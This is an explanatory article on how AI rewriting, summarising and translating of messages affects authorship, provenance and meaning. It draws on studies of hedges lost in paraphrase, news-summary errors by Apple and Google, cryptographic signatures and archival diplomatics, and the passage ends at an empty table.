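# Authorship and provenance of messages rewritten by AI

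## Where AI rewrites messages, and what can be lost

The author of a text is the person or body whose will it expresses and who answers for its content. Its provenance is its documented history, including where it came from, who or what changed it, and when. Readers of letters and memos have usually taken both for granted, because the words that arrived were the ones the sender had sent. Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Gemini, now correct, translate, shorten and summarise much of what people write before anyone reads it, so that assumption is no longer safe.

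Here, rewriting means any change that an AI system makes to the words of an existing message, from a grammar fix to a full translation. The system turns a source text (the words the author settled on) into a rewritten text (the words the system produces and the reader receives). The writer, meaning whoever or whatever chose the words, may then differ from the author. This also happened before AI, for example when an assistant drafted a director's letters and the director was still their author.

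A supplier of industrial pumps types this to a customer: "We can probably deliver the 40 pumps by 12 May if the seals arrive this week." The supplier clicks a polishing button and sends the new version: "We can most likely deliver the 40 pumps by 12 May, provided the seals arrive this week." The customer's mail program condenses this to one line: "Supplier will deliver 40 pumps by 12 May." The customer reads only that line and books an installation crew, but the pumps come late. The customer insists that the supplier promised a date, and the supplier insists that it gave a conditional estimate, because each is honestly reporting the text they saw.

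### At the sender, in the channel, at the reader

The supplier's polishing button is a common tool. Gmail's version, Help me write, runs on Gemini, Google's family of AI models, and for some time offered preset changes such as Polish, Formalize and Shorten. *New refinement capabilities allow custom editing with Help me write in Gmail* (2026) describes an update that also lets users type their own instructions, for instance to add a deadline to a request. Adding a deadline goes beyond polishing, because it changes what the message asks of its reader. In November Google (2026) extended Help me write to all adult users of Workspace, its suite for offices and schools, and switched it on by default.

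People mostly ask such tools to rewrite text, not to compose it from nothing. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified a representative sample of conversations and found that writing was the most common use at work. According to a digest of the findings by the United Nations University (UNU), writing made up about 40% of work messages, and two-thirds of all writing requests were for changes to text the user had supplied. Microsoft's researchers found a similar pattern in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in the company's office programs. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sampled 175,274 prompts from one week in February 2026, and almost a quarter were requests to edit text. Between June and September 2025, the share of prompts for refining some piece of content had already risen from under 22% to 28.5%. These counts cover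 only the chat window, so they miss everyone who presses a button inside the mail program itself, as the pump supplier did.

Estimates for published text come from AI detectors, which look for statistical traces of a model's style. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimated that, by late 2024, about 18% of text in consumer complaints to the US financial regulator and up to 24% in corporate press releases was AI-assisted. Growth had flattened by then, and the researchers could not tell whether adoption had peaked or newer models had become harder to detect. Growth across the wider web has since sped up. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) corrected for the detectors' known errors and estimated that 24% of crawlable pages held AI-generated or AI-edited text in August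 2026. That share had risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since early 2025, compared with 4.6 in the two years before. It ranged from 11.6% on the best-connected sites to 27.5% on the least connected, which include most small-business sites.

Authors also have a reason to keep using AI. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, scored 995,629 LinkedIn posts for AI writing on a scale from 0 to 1 and compared posts by the same author. Each 0.1 increase in score was associated with 1.5% more reactions and comments. Length explained most of the difference, so the effect may be due more to longer posts than to better prose.

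Rewriting in the channel happens after the sender sends a message and before the reader sees it, and it can happen without either of them asking for it. X's AI system, Grok, translates posts automatically. PiunikaWeb (2026) dates the worldwide rollout to April, and readers who want the original have to turn the feature off. Threads is also testing automatic translation, showing American users Chinese, Japanese and Korean posts in English (Hutchinson, 2026, *Threads tests automatic post translations*). Someone who posts in Korean may not know what English words readers have seen under their name.

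Platforms rewrite headlines too. According to CJR's *The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO* (2026), Google Discover, the news feed in Google's phone app, put the headline "US reverses foreign drone ban" on a PCMag article that reported the opposite. Google says such lines are titles for trending topics, but they look like headlines and often link to a single story. In a separate Search experiment, Google replaced The Verge's headline about Microsoft renaming its Copilot products with "Copilot Changes: Marketing Teams at it Again". The replacement had no factual errors, but nobody at The Verge would have written it. Google called the experiment a small test and has no plans to roll it out.

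AI can also rewrite a message in the reader's own software, which the sender usually can't see. The November change that gave all Workspace users Help me write also gave them AI Overviews, which appear above long email threads and condense the replies into key points, so Google now offers rewriting to both sender and reader. AI Inbox turns a whole mailbox into a briefing of things to do. Mehta (2026), in *More Gmail users can now use Gemini to skim through work emails*, reported that it reached Workspace users in October, in English and in the US. Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* gives the number of Gmail users as 3 billion, which is an upper limit on the reach of these features but little guide to how many people read the summary and skip the mail.

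Apple's notification summaries are the nearest real case to the pumps. In late 2024 the feature, which shortens alerts from other companies' apps to a line or so, turned a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister into "Netanyahu arrested". Willison (2024) described this and a false summary of a BBC headline, and argued that nobody should have a model summarize headlines without human review. A warrant may lead to an arrest, much as an estimate may lead to a delivery, and in both cases the summary presented the possible outcome as settled. Apple switched the feature off for news apps in mid-January 2025 and brought it back in iOS 26. 9to5Mac's *Here’s what Apple Intelligence summarized news notifications look like on iOS 26* shows that news summaries now have a different visual style. Pixel Envy's *Apple Intelligence News Summaries Are Back in the Fourth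 Beta Builds* quotes a new red warning that "summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines". Willison also understood that the summaries come from a small model running on the phone. If so, a publisher can learn what its readers saw only if one of them sends a screenshot.

### Who said it, who answers for it, what it can prove

In the dispute over the pumps, asking what the supplier promised raises three questions, and their answers may differ.

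Attribution is the question of who said something. The polished sentence is the supplier's statement, because the supplier had the result on screen and pressed send, even though a tool chose "most likely" and "provided". The supplier is the subject of the summary line, and the customer took it for the supplier's word, but the supplier never saw it and would have refused to send it. The customer's own software wrote it to describe the supplier's message, and the description was wrong.

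People are often accountable for words they did not choose. In *AI-generated content, trust and authorship*, an article she produced with ChatGPT, Kerstin Cable of the University of Kent's AI team points out that nobody distrusts a politician merely for reading out a speech someone else wrote. She argues that readers can trust AI-generated text only if a human is responsible for its quality and truth. By that standard, the supplier is responsible for the polished sentence, including any mistake the tool made in it. Nobody is responsible for the summary in the same way. The customer relied on it without opening the email, the customer's IT department may have left the feature on, and a software company built the feature. Each has some share of the responsibility, but how large a share is open to argument.

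The evidentiary value of each version depends on what someone wants to prove. The summary line is poor evidence of a promise but decent evidence of what the customer saw, and so of why the customer booked a crew. The sent email is the best evidence of what the supplier told the customer. The sentence the supplier first typed, if a copy survives, is the closest thing to a record of what the supplier thought, which matters if the customer alleges that the supplier knew all along that the date was hopeless. But the customer never received that sentence, so it cannot show what was offered.

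A perfect detector would label both the polished email and the summary "rewritten by AI", so the label would not separate them. Yet the email kept the estimate and the condition and has an author who approved it, while the summary dropped both and has no such author. The parties would have the same quarrel without AI if a colleague in the customer's office skimmed the email and left a note saying "Supplier will deliver 40 pumps by 12 May", and no label would apply to that note. Cable makes the general point that a watermark can show whether AI took part but cannot settle authorship.

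A label can prompt readers to be careful. A customer who knew that the line was a machine summary had a reason to open the email. But a bare label leaves out the information that helps, which is where the rewriting took place and that the original is one click away. Labels also become less informative each year as AI text becomes more common. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 40% of long LinkedIn posts are AI-generated, and Visokay and colleagues include a page in their count whether a model wrote all of it or only revised a person's text. A label that applies to a quarter of the web, and equally to light copy-edits and wholesale inventions, doesn't help readers judge very precisely what to distrust.

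In Persuasion's *You Can't Trust Anything Anyone Writes*, Talia Barnes argues that when a manager sends a team AI-written congratulations, the message is not really the manager's own, however kind the intention. She has a point about thanks, condolences and apologies, because the effort is part of what the message conveys. Her argument has little bearing on practical messages, such as one giving a delivery date or the supplier's email in the pump dispute.

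### Hashes, signatures and certificates

If the label does not help, the parties need a way to establish which words the supplier sent and whether anyone changed them afterwards. Cryptography has offered a good method for decades. The method has three parts, and the arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand with small numbers.

A hash is a short number computed from a file, which changes if any part of the file changes. A toy version numbers the letters from a = 1 to z = 26. It starts at zero, and for each letter of a word it multiplies the running total by 7, adds the letter's number and keeps only the last three digits. The word "can" gives 3, then 3 × 7 + 1 = 22, then 22 × 7 + 14 = 168. The word "will" gives 23, 170, 202 and 426. So "can" in the supplier's email and "will" in the customer's summary have different hashes.

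The toy is useless for security, since the letters "vn" also come to 168 and a forger could swap one for the other. Real hash functions are built to prevent this. SHA-256, a very common one, has about 10^77 possible results, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same result.

A digital signature is a code made with a private key over a hash. The signer's software creates two linked numbers, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. Say the supplier's public key is the pair 1003 and 3, and its private key is 619. Signing and checking then go as follows:

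1. The supplier computes the hash of "can", which is 168.
2. The supplier raises 168 to the power 619, divides by 1003 and keeps the remainder, 77. That is the signature, and it travels with the word.
3. The customer computes the hash of the word that arrived.
4. The customer raises 77 to the power 3, which is 456,533, divides by 1003 and gets a remainder of 168.
5. If the results of steps 3 and 4 agree, the word is the one that the holder of the private key signed.

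If someone changes "can" to "will" in transit, step 3 gives 426 but step 4 still gives 168, so the check fails. To make it pass, the forger would need a new signature, which requires the private key. In this toy example, anyone can work out that key by factoring 1003 into 17 × 59. Real keys of this kind, called RSA keys, use numbers of 600 digits or more that nobody can factor with ordinary computers.

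So far the check ties the word to a key but not to a company, because an impostor could publish a public key under the supplier's name. A certificate ties the key to the supplier. A certificate authority, an organisation that checks identities, confirms that the key belongs to the supplier, writes the name, the key and an expiry date into a small file, and signs that file with its own private key. The customer's software checks the authority's signature by the same arithmetic. If the authority is not on the list that came with the software, the software looks for a certificate in which a higher authority identifies it, and continues upward until it reaches an authority on the list.

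A digital signature check does not measure meaning. If the supplier had signed the typed sentence and then polished it, changing "probably" to "most likely" would have broken the signature just as changing "can" to "will" would. A harmless copy-edit, a translation and a fraud all fail the check in the same way. A pass shows that the key holder signed exactly these words, but not who chose them or whether they are true.

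What a signature can verify therefore depends on where the message was rewritten. Many mail servers sign each message automatically as it leaves, using a system called DKIM, which publishes the key under the company's internet domain and needs no certificate. The supplier's tool polished the message before it was signed, so the signature is valid for the polished sentence but doesn't show what was originally typed. A translation in the channel replaces the signed words, so the signature no longer matches what the reader sees. A summary at the reader's end leaves the signed email unchanged in the mailbox and adds an unsigned line above it. The customer can open the email and verify its signature, but that check doesn't cover the summary line that led to the installation crew being sent out on 12 May.

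## What rewriting changes in a message

A signature check fails after any change in wording, whether someone fixed a typo or dropped a condition. To find out which changes matter, researchers have to compare the meaning of the source text and the rewritten text. They have made thousands of these comparisons, mostly with scientific papers, radiology reports, news and student essays. None of the comparisons tested delivery dates, so the evidence applies to the pumps only by analogy.

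### Hedges, conditions and scope

Hedges are words such as "probably" or "may" that show how sure the author is. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured how often language models change that certainty when asked only to paraphrase, simplify or rewrite a text in a news style. A separate model compared each source text with its rewrite, without knowing which was which, and picked the one that stated the main finding with more certainty or marked a tie. It then repeated the comparison with the order swapped. The distortion rate is the share of pairs in which certainty rose or fell.

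As a check on the model's verdicts, 129 people judged 240 pairs. Its verdicts correlated better with the group average than a typical person's did (rank correlation of 0.47 against 0.34), but the people agreed with one another only weakly. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, and the direction of the errors is more reliable.

Five models paraphrased 397 single-sentence scientific findings, and 37.5% to 64% of the paraphrases differed in certainty from the source. When the models were told to report the findings as The New York Times would, the rate reached about 75% for two of them. On 800 sentences from radiology reports, the rate was 12.5% to 38.3%. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Hedged statements were affected most, with four of the five models making 50% to 75% of the least certain scientific findings sound more certain. In one report, a radiologist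 listed chronic lung disease among the possible explanations for a widened space behind the breastbone, but the paraphrase gave it as the cause.

When journalists covered the same scientific findings, 23.9% of their versions also differed in certainty from the papers. The lowest rate for any model on the news task was 44%, though the comparison is loose because the journalists had more than one sentence to work from. The models did better with whole documents, changing the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims in academic abstracts and 2% to 5% of the sentences in full radiology reports, although nobody had checked the whole-document version of the measure against human readers.

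A statement's scope is the range of cases it covers. "If the seals arrive this week" limits the supplier's estimate much as "among youths with type 2 diabetes" limits the result of a drug trial. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading journals. They coded a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category of people or things without giving a quantity, used the present tense for a past result, or recommended an action.

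The odds of a broad conclusion were twice as high in the summaries as in the abstracts. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, while Claude's summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. One trial had found that dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people who were already on certain treatments or on none. In LLaMA's summary, the drug was effective and safe for youths with type 2 diabetes. Some of the changes the researchers counted are milder, such as "is associated" in place of "was associated", which would mislead few readers. Sentences without a quantity are riskier because laypeople, scientists and language models interpret them differently, as Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025) found in a follow-up, *Generics in science communication*.

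Asking for accuracy is an unreliable remedy. When Peters and Chin-Yee told the models not to introduce inaccuracies, the odds of a broad conclusion nearly doubled. Belem and colleagues combined three instructions, which cut distortion from 64.3% to 41.9% on news rewrites and from 50.6% to 40.1% on paraphrases. Explicitly telling the models to preserve certainty mostly balanced the errors, so that they understated about as often as they overstated. The two teams also got different results for temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choice is. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the lowest temperature cut the odds of overgeneralising by 76%, whereas Belem and colleagues found that it made certainty distortion worse, so advice about settings evidently doesn't carry over from one task to another.

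Some overstatement is already in the source text. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) had a model judge how strongly papers stated their main result. In some fields, the model judged the result as more strongly stated in the abstract than in the discussion section, so a faithful summary of an abstract can still overstate the paper's result. The test used one model and a small set of journals.

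The supplier's own tool only polished the email, and polishing looks safer than summarising. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) applied everyday rewriting requests, such as fixing the grammar or making the text flow, to claims from academic writing, with an added instruction to keep the meaning. Annotators rarely found changes of meaning, but they disagreed about which claims had changed.

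Polishing can reverse a writer's meaning. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, all written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready". Told to correct only the grammar, Claude Haiku deleted "perhaps" and wrote that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, which contradicted the student's conclusion. Across the essays, the models' revisions moved the text further than the students' own revisions did, and mostly in one direction, as measured by embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place similar texts close together. Embeddings also react to vocabulary, so this result is weak evidence of how often a conclusion flips.

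### Words under the wrong name

A summary can also attribute words to someone who never used them. The largest test comes from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, rated more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that 31% had serious sourcing problems (missing, misleading or incorrect attributions) and 20% had major errors of accuracy. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing.

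These systems were answering questions, not rewriting a supplied message, so the 45% does not carry over to a mail summary. The sourcing figure is more relevant because it measures how often an answer about the news fails to attribute a statement properly. A companion toolkit from the EBU and BBC distinguishes several such failures, including invented links and credit to the wrong outlet when one republishes another's story.

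In July 2026 the EBU was still citing the 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), and the share of people who use chatbots for news had reached 10%. Other tests from 2026 covered different questions. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, describes a trial in which the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested chatbots and search engines on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots mostly debunked the stories and repeated them uncritically less often than search engines did, but the AI summaries above search results did worse. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, found a common pattern in which chatbots got the facts right but the context wrong.

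In December 2024, Apple's notification summaries attributed a false claim to the BBC. The feature condensed BBC News alerts into a single notification that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself", according to 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence botched a notification summary about Luigi Mangione*. Police had arrested Mangione that week as the suspected killer of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, but he had not shot himself. The BBC complained, and MacRumors' *Apple Faces Criticism Over AI-Generated News Headline Summaries* (2024) reported that Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, wanted Apple to withdraw the feature.

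More errors followed. Mediaite's *Apple Suspends AI News Alerts After False BBC Story* lists an alert that declared Luke Littler the winner of the world darts final before he had played it, and another that falsely said the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay.

Apple first promised only to make clearer which text was a summary. Two weeks later, it went further in a test version of its next software update, according to 9to5Mac's *iOS 18.3 temporarily disables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for select apps, more* (2025). The Decoder's *Apple pauses AI-generated news summaries after serious accuracy issues surface* reports that Apple turned summaries off for news and entertainment apps, italicized the rest, added a warning about mistakes and let users switch summaries off from the lock screen. When news summaries returned in iOS 26, they carried the red warning about changed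 meaning. Italics and warnings help readers see that a machine chose the words, but readers still have to open the notification to see the BBC's own wording.

Google tested AI-written headlines in Discover and then made them a permanent feature. In December 2025 The Verge noticed that Discover was replacing publishers' headlines with AI-written ones of about four words. Ars Technica had warned readers not to expect a console's price for Valve's Steam Machine, a gaming computer. Discover gave the article the headline "Steam Machine price revealed", but Android Authority pointed out that the article revealed no price. A 9to5Google headline that recommended the slower of two wireless chargers became "Qi2 slows down older Pixels". The Decoder noted that such clickbait is against Google's own rules for Discover.

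The publication's name appeared next to each new headline. A notice disclosed the use of AI, but according to The Verge's *Google is experimentally replacing news headlines with AI clickbait nonsense*, readers saw it only after tapping "See more", and it did not identify which words the AI had written. Google described the headlines as a small experiment. Hollister (2026) reports in *Google won't stop replacing our news headlines with terrible AI* that by late January Google was calling them a feature that "performs well for user satisfaction", and that he was still finding misleading ones every time he looked.

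Google then tested AI headlines in ordinary Search results, where one replaced the title of The Verge's Copilot story. *Google's AI Is Rewriting Headlines* (Jungco, 2026) reported that these headlines sometimes removed context or changed the meaning. Search Engine Journal added that Google does not disclose when it rewrites a headline in Search, so publishers have to check their stories one by one. It quoted Hollister, who compared the practice to a bookstore "ripping the covers off the books it puts on display".

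### Rewriting the rewritten text

The pump message went through two rewritings, and a translation for a foreign customer would add another. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small models translate English documents into another language and back, up to 100 times. In one original BBC story, a court fined a lorry driver after his load of slabs fell off and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. After ten rounds of translation through Thai, a bus was fined $50,000 in the story. After fifty rounds, the bus was receiving $50,000 in compensation.

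The researchers scored each version by the share of its facts that the original supported, on a scale from 0 to 1. On news, the better of the two models lost an average of about 0.004 points per round when translating through French and 0.018 through Thai. A chain that mixed two models and four intermediate languages scored 0.054 after ten rounds, so the original supported only about one fact in twenty. Low temperature and stricter instructions slowed the decline. The models were small even for 2025, and few messages pass through ten translations, so the lorry story shows how errors build on errors but is weak evidence of what happens to a normal email.

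When a model repeatedly rephrases a sentence within one language, the output can settle into a loop. In an example from *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), one model changed "We begin with a prologue" to "We start with a prologue", then kept switching between the two. Another model dropped the author's "we" in the first round and never restored it, alternating between "The story commences" and "The narrative begins".

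Belem and colleagues found both patterns in chains of five paraphrases. For scientific findings, nearly all the distortion came with the first paraphrase. For radiology sentences it kept growing, and the share that Claude Haiku 4.5 made more certain rose from 20% after one round to 40% after five. The radiology text had 4.84 markers of uncertainty per 100 words, compared with 1.54 in the scientific text. This may explain the difference, since a paraphrase can drop any of these markers. The supplier's sentence has one "probably" in sixteen words, or about six per hundred. This is thin evidence, but it suggests that a cautious estimate like the supplier's would become more distorted with each rewrite.

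### Voice and temper

Rewriting also removes traces of the writer. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 880,000 texts from seven datasets. After ChatGPT's release, writing complexity varied less from text to text among Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts. Because other things also changed in those years, and the abstracts were already converging, the team ran a controlled test in which three models polished 2,000 texts from before ChatGPT. The variance in complexity usually fell, by 21% to 50% where the drop was significant. It rose by about 23% in one case, when a model corrected the grammar of abstracts.

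The team also trained classifiers to infer writers' traits from their writing, then applied them to AI-polished versions. Accuracy scores fell by about six points on average but stayed above chance. For age group, the score dropped from 0.351 to 0.260, against a chance level of 0.244, so polishing had removed nearly all of that signal. The errors skewed toward classifying writers as older, male and Democratic. Polishing leaves less evidence for anyone who relies on style to identify a writer, including in court.

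Writers notice some of these changes. Abdulhai and colleagues ran a trial in which 100 people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness, some with access to a model. Those who relied heavily on it found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied as people who wrote unaided. The heavy users' essays were also 68.9% more likely to take no side.

Polishing a message can remove its mood, which is more useful to a reader than its style. Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, asked four models to polish messages that human annotators had already rated for hostility, politeness and other qualities. In one comment, "some drunk moron will start another one soon" became "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs". For every 10% of the words that a model changed, a reader model lost 9.7%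 of its ability to rank messages by toxicity and 7.8% of its ability to rank them by politeness. The loss was under 1% for irony, empathy, sentiment and topic. The damage depended heavily on which model did the polishing. Qwen3-14B changed a tenth of the words and kept nearly all of the signals, while Llama-3.1-8B changed 36% and kept 42% of the toxicity signal.

Rewriting a message to make it calmer can hide the sender's anger or hostility, even if many people would call the result an improvement. A customer who writes a furious third complaint about late pumps wants the supplier to know they are furious, and a moderator looking for threats needs to see them. In a simulation in which half of all senders polished their messages, ranking messages by toxicity identified 73% of the most hostile senders who wrote unaided and 6% of those who polished theirs.

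### When AI does as well as people

Several tests favour AI summaries over human ones. Peters and Chin-Yee cite earlier research on clinical texts in which the best-adapted models' summaries were preferred for completeness and correctness. Their own comparison favoured the human summaries, since the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries of the same articles. However, the human summaries set a high standard because specialists wrote them for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek.

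*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tested stronger models with questions about research on microbes and cancer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro invented or distorted nothing in 75 long answers, and their smaller versions made only a few such errors. All of them left things out, and Gemini 2.5 Pro left out the most. The pump customer's summary line also went wrong by omission, so these results are only partly reassuring for that case.

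Newer and larger models do not reliably keep hedges better. Belem and colleagues compared versions within three model families on the tasks with the most distortion, and their rates show the share of rewrites that changed the certainty of the source text:

| Model | Scientific finding as news | Radiology sentence, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 44.3% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 39.5% | 11.1% |
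| GPT-5.4 | 46.1% | 19.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 29.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.8% | 27.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7% | 27.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 75.3% | 24.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5% | 18.6% |

Claude improved a good deal on news and hardly at all on radiology, and the mid-sized GPT model beat the large one on both. The EBU and BBC also reported some improvement in news answers since the BBC's first, smaller study, but cautioned that the two sets of results are not directly comparable. Invented facts seem to be declining faster than overstatement, which can occur even when a model gets every fact right, as when it turns "may" into "is".

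### What a reader can notice

Readers can detect some changes from the rewritten text or with a quick check. They may find that a false event conflicts with other reports, as the Mangione alert did, that an article doesn't give the price its headline promised, or that an invented link doesn't work. Generic prose may make them suspect AI without any checking, though it doesn't reveal what the AI changed. The other signs require a check, and Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

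Readers can't tell from a rewritten message that a hedge has been removed. "Supplier will deliver 40 pumps by 12 May" looks ordinary, and so does a drug summary without its 26 weeks or a polite version of a furious complaint. Chen and Chen tested whether a reader model could learn to recover what polishing removes. After they retrained their model on polished messages, it recovered only 39% of the lost toxicity signal. Another model, which was told that an AI had polished the message, recovered 6%. Polishing had made messages of very different hostility nearly identical, so most of the lost information could be recovered only from the source text.

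The original text of a rewritten message is not always available. When heise online covered the Mangione alert in *False information from Apple Intelligence*, it had the BBC's screenshot of the summary but could not tell what the original notification had said.

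## What diplomatics asks of a record

Historians are often in heise online's position, with a document in front of them and no access to what came before it. They developed diplomatics for this problem. It is the study of how documents come into being, what form they take, and how they relate to their makers and to the facts in them. The name comes from "diploma", which at first meant a hinged pair of tablets and later any solemn document from a ruler. In *Diplomatics* (1989), the first of six articles, the archival scholar Luciana Duranti argued that the methods historians use on medieval charters also work on memos and computer files.

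### From charters to computer files

In the ancient world, people accepted a document as authentic if it came from the right place, such as a temple or a public archive. Forgers exploited this by placing their documents in them. In the sixth century, the emperor Justinian's lawyers wrote tests of a document's outward form into his law code, but the tests covered only documents of their own day.

A dispute between Jesuit and Benedictine scholars produced a general method for testing whether documents are authentic. In 1675 the Jesuit Daniel van Papenbroeck published principles for judging old parchments and used them to condemn a charter of the Frankish king Dagobert I. He was wrong, and his verdict cast suspicion on all the charters of Dagobert's dynasty, most of which belonged to the Benedictine monastery of Saint-Denis. Jean Mabillon, a Benedictine who had lived there, replied in 1681 with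 *De re diplomatica*. He sorted about 200 documents into broad groups and compared their material, ink, script, language, formulas, signatures and seals. After that, a forger had to match all of these to the place and date on the charter.

In the nineteenth century, scholars turned from how a document looked to how people had made it. Julius Ficker noticed that some charters bore a date that did not fit the place of issue, and concluded that clerks could write down a ruler's act at a different time from when he performed it. Theodor von Sickel compared documents from a single chancery, the office that wrote a ruler's documents, and judged each by how that office worked. This approach suits AI rewriting better than Mabillon's, because an email polished by AI can look just like one written without it, and they differ only in how they were made.

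### Act, persons, form and stage

Duranti applies diplomatics to records, meaning documents that someone makes or receives in the course of an activity and keeps as evidence of it. Every record has an act behind it, which is something a person wants to do or put in writing, such as a sale, an appointment or an estimate. The form of a record is everything about it except its particular people and subjects. It includes where the date, address and signature appear. A reader can recognise an invoice by its form even with every name and sum blacked out.

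According to the third article of Duranti's *Diplomatics*, a document needs at least three persons to exist. The author is the person with the authority to issue the document, or in whose name someone else issues it. The addressee is the person it is for. The writer is the person responsible for the wording, so choosing the words is not enough to make someone or something the writer. One human being can fill several of these roles. In a grant of powers from Lower Canada, George III was the author, and the lieutenant-governor, Alured Clarke, signed it as the writer. A secretary who types a letter is not its writer, because a secretary usually has no authority over the wording, but a colleague who answers someone's letters on general instructions is the writer of the replies.

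The author of a record need not know its words, or even approve of the act. Charles II of England did not know about some of the things his officials did in his name and opposed others, but he was the author of them all because the officials acted by his command.

*Why a world gone digital needs archival theory more than ever before* (Duranti, 2022) adds two persons for digital records. The originator is the person whose account generated the record. The creator is the person whose files contain it, so a company counts as the creator of the letters it receives and keeps.

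The stage of a document depends on how finished it is. A draft is a provisional version that its maker expects to correct. An original is the first complete version that can have the effect its author wants. Everything else is a copy, and Duranti distinguishes several kinds. A simple copy transcribes the words, while an imitative copy, such as a photocopy, also reproduces the look. A pseudo-original imitates the original to deceive. An authentic copy carries an official's certificate that it matches its source. The certificate covers only the match, so an official can issue an authentic copy of a forgery. A later document may also quote an earlier one in full to renew its effect.

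### Authentic, reliable and accurate

A record is authentic if it is what it purports to be and nobody has altered or corrupted it. Duranti divides authenticity into identity and integrity. Identity consists of the facts that distinguish a record from others, such as the people involved, its dates, the matter it concerns and its links to other records. Integrity means that the record is complete and unaltered in all essential respects.

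A digital signature protects a stricter kind of integrity, under which no bit of the file may change. Archives can't meet that standard for long, because they have to convert files as software ages. Duranti therefore compares a digital signature to a seal. The record is complete without the signature, so the recipient can verify it, note the result and the time, and detach it.

Reliability is how far a reader can trust a record as a statement of fact. In her 1995 article *Reliability and Authenticity*, Duranti writes that it depends only on how complete the record's form is and how tightly the organisation controls the procedure for making it. She compares a signed memo that a manager sends through the records office with the same memo sent straight to an employee's inbox. Both are originals, but the employee can act on the first and ought to check the second. Accuracy is whether the facts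 in the record are right.

A record can have some of these qualities and lack others. Medieval landholders who lost their charters to fire or war sometimes made new ones with the same content. The new charters were forgeries, with counterfeit seals and signatures and small errors of form that gave away their later date, but the grants in them were real. Conversely, an office can follow its procedures and still issue a certificate with a false statement in it. The certificate is genuine in origin and correct in form, but it misleads anyone who relies on it. In 1989 Duranti called the truth of a document's content its "historical authenticity". Her later work uses "authenticity" only for identity and integrity, so a truthful forgery does not count as authentic in any sense.

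Proving that a record is authentic also doesn't make it reliable. In 1995, when organisations were starting to put electronic seals and time stamps on their messages, Duranti warned that a seal preserves a carelessly made message just as it is. Electronic records of the time, she wrote, "might be authentic, but they are certainly not reliable". The automatic signature on the pump supplier's email likewise can't show that anyone had checked the stock of pump seals before estimating a date.

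### The pump messages under test

The sentence the supplier typed is a draft, because the supplier meant to improve it and never sent it. Duranti rates drafts highly as evidence of what an author intended, but a draft normally has no legal force of its own.

The polished email is an original, and it is the supplier's. It is complete, it is the first version in that form, and it could do what the supplier wanted, which was to give the customer a conditional date. If the supplier is a company, the company is the author and the employee who sent the email is the writer.

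In 1990 Duranti rejected a proposal to give the designers of electronic systems a share in authorship, remarking that WordPerfect was not the author of a letter she wrote with it. But WordPerfect, a word processor, did not choose her words, whereas a polishing tool does. In that respect the tool is more like the colleague who answers the post, except that it can't be responsible for anything. The employee takes that responsibility by reading the new sentence and deciding to send it. If the employee sent the email without reading it, the company would still be the author, just as Charles II was the author of acts he knew nothing about. But the email would be less reliable, because no person had checked its wording.

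Strictly speaking, the email the customer opens a week later is a copy. Duranti holds that no original survives in a digital system, because the software stores the header, text and attachments separately and reassembles them each time someone opens the message. An archive can keep only the ability to reproduce it. This makes little difference to the pump dispute as long as every reproduction has the same words.

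The summary line fits none of the categories of copy. It does not transcribe the email or reproduce its look, no official certified it, and nobody meant it to deceive. It is a new document about the email. To identify the persons behind a document, Duranti asks eight questions, and the two messages give very different answers:

| Question | Polished email | Summary line |
|---|---|---|
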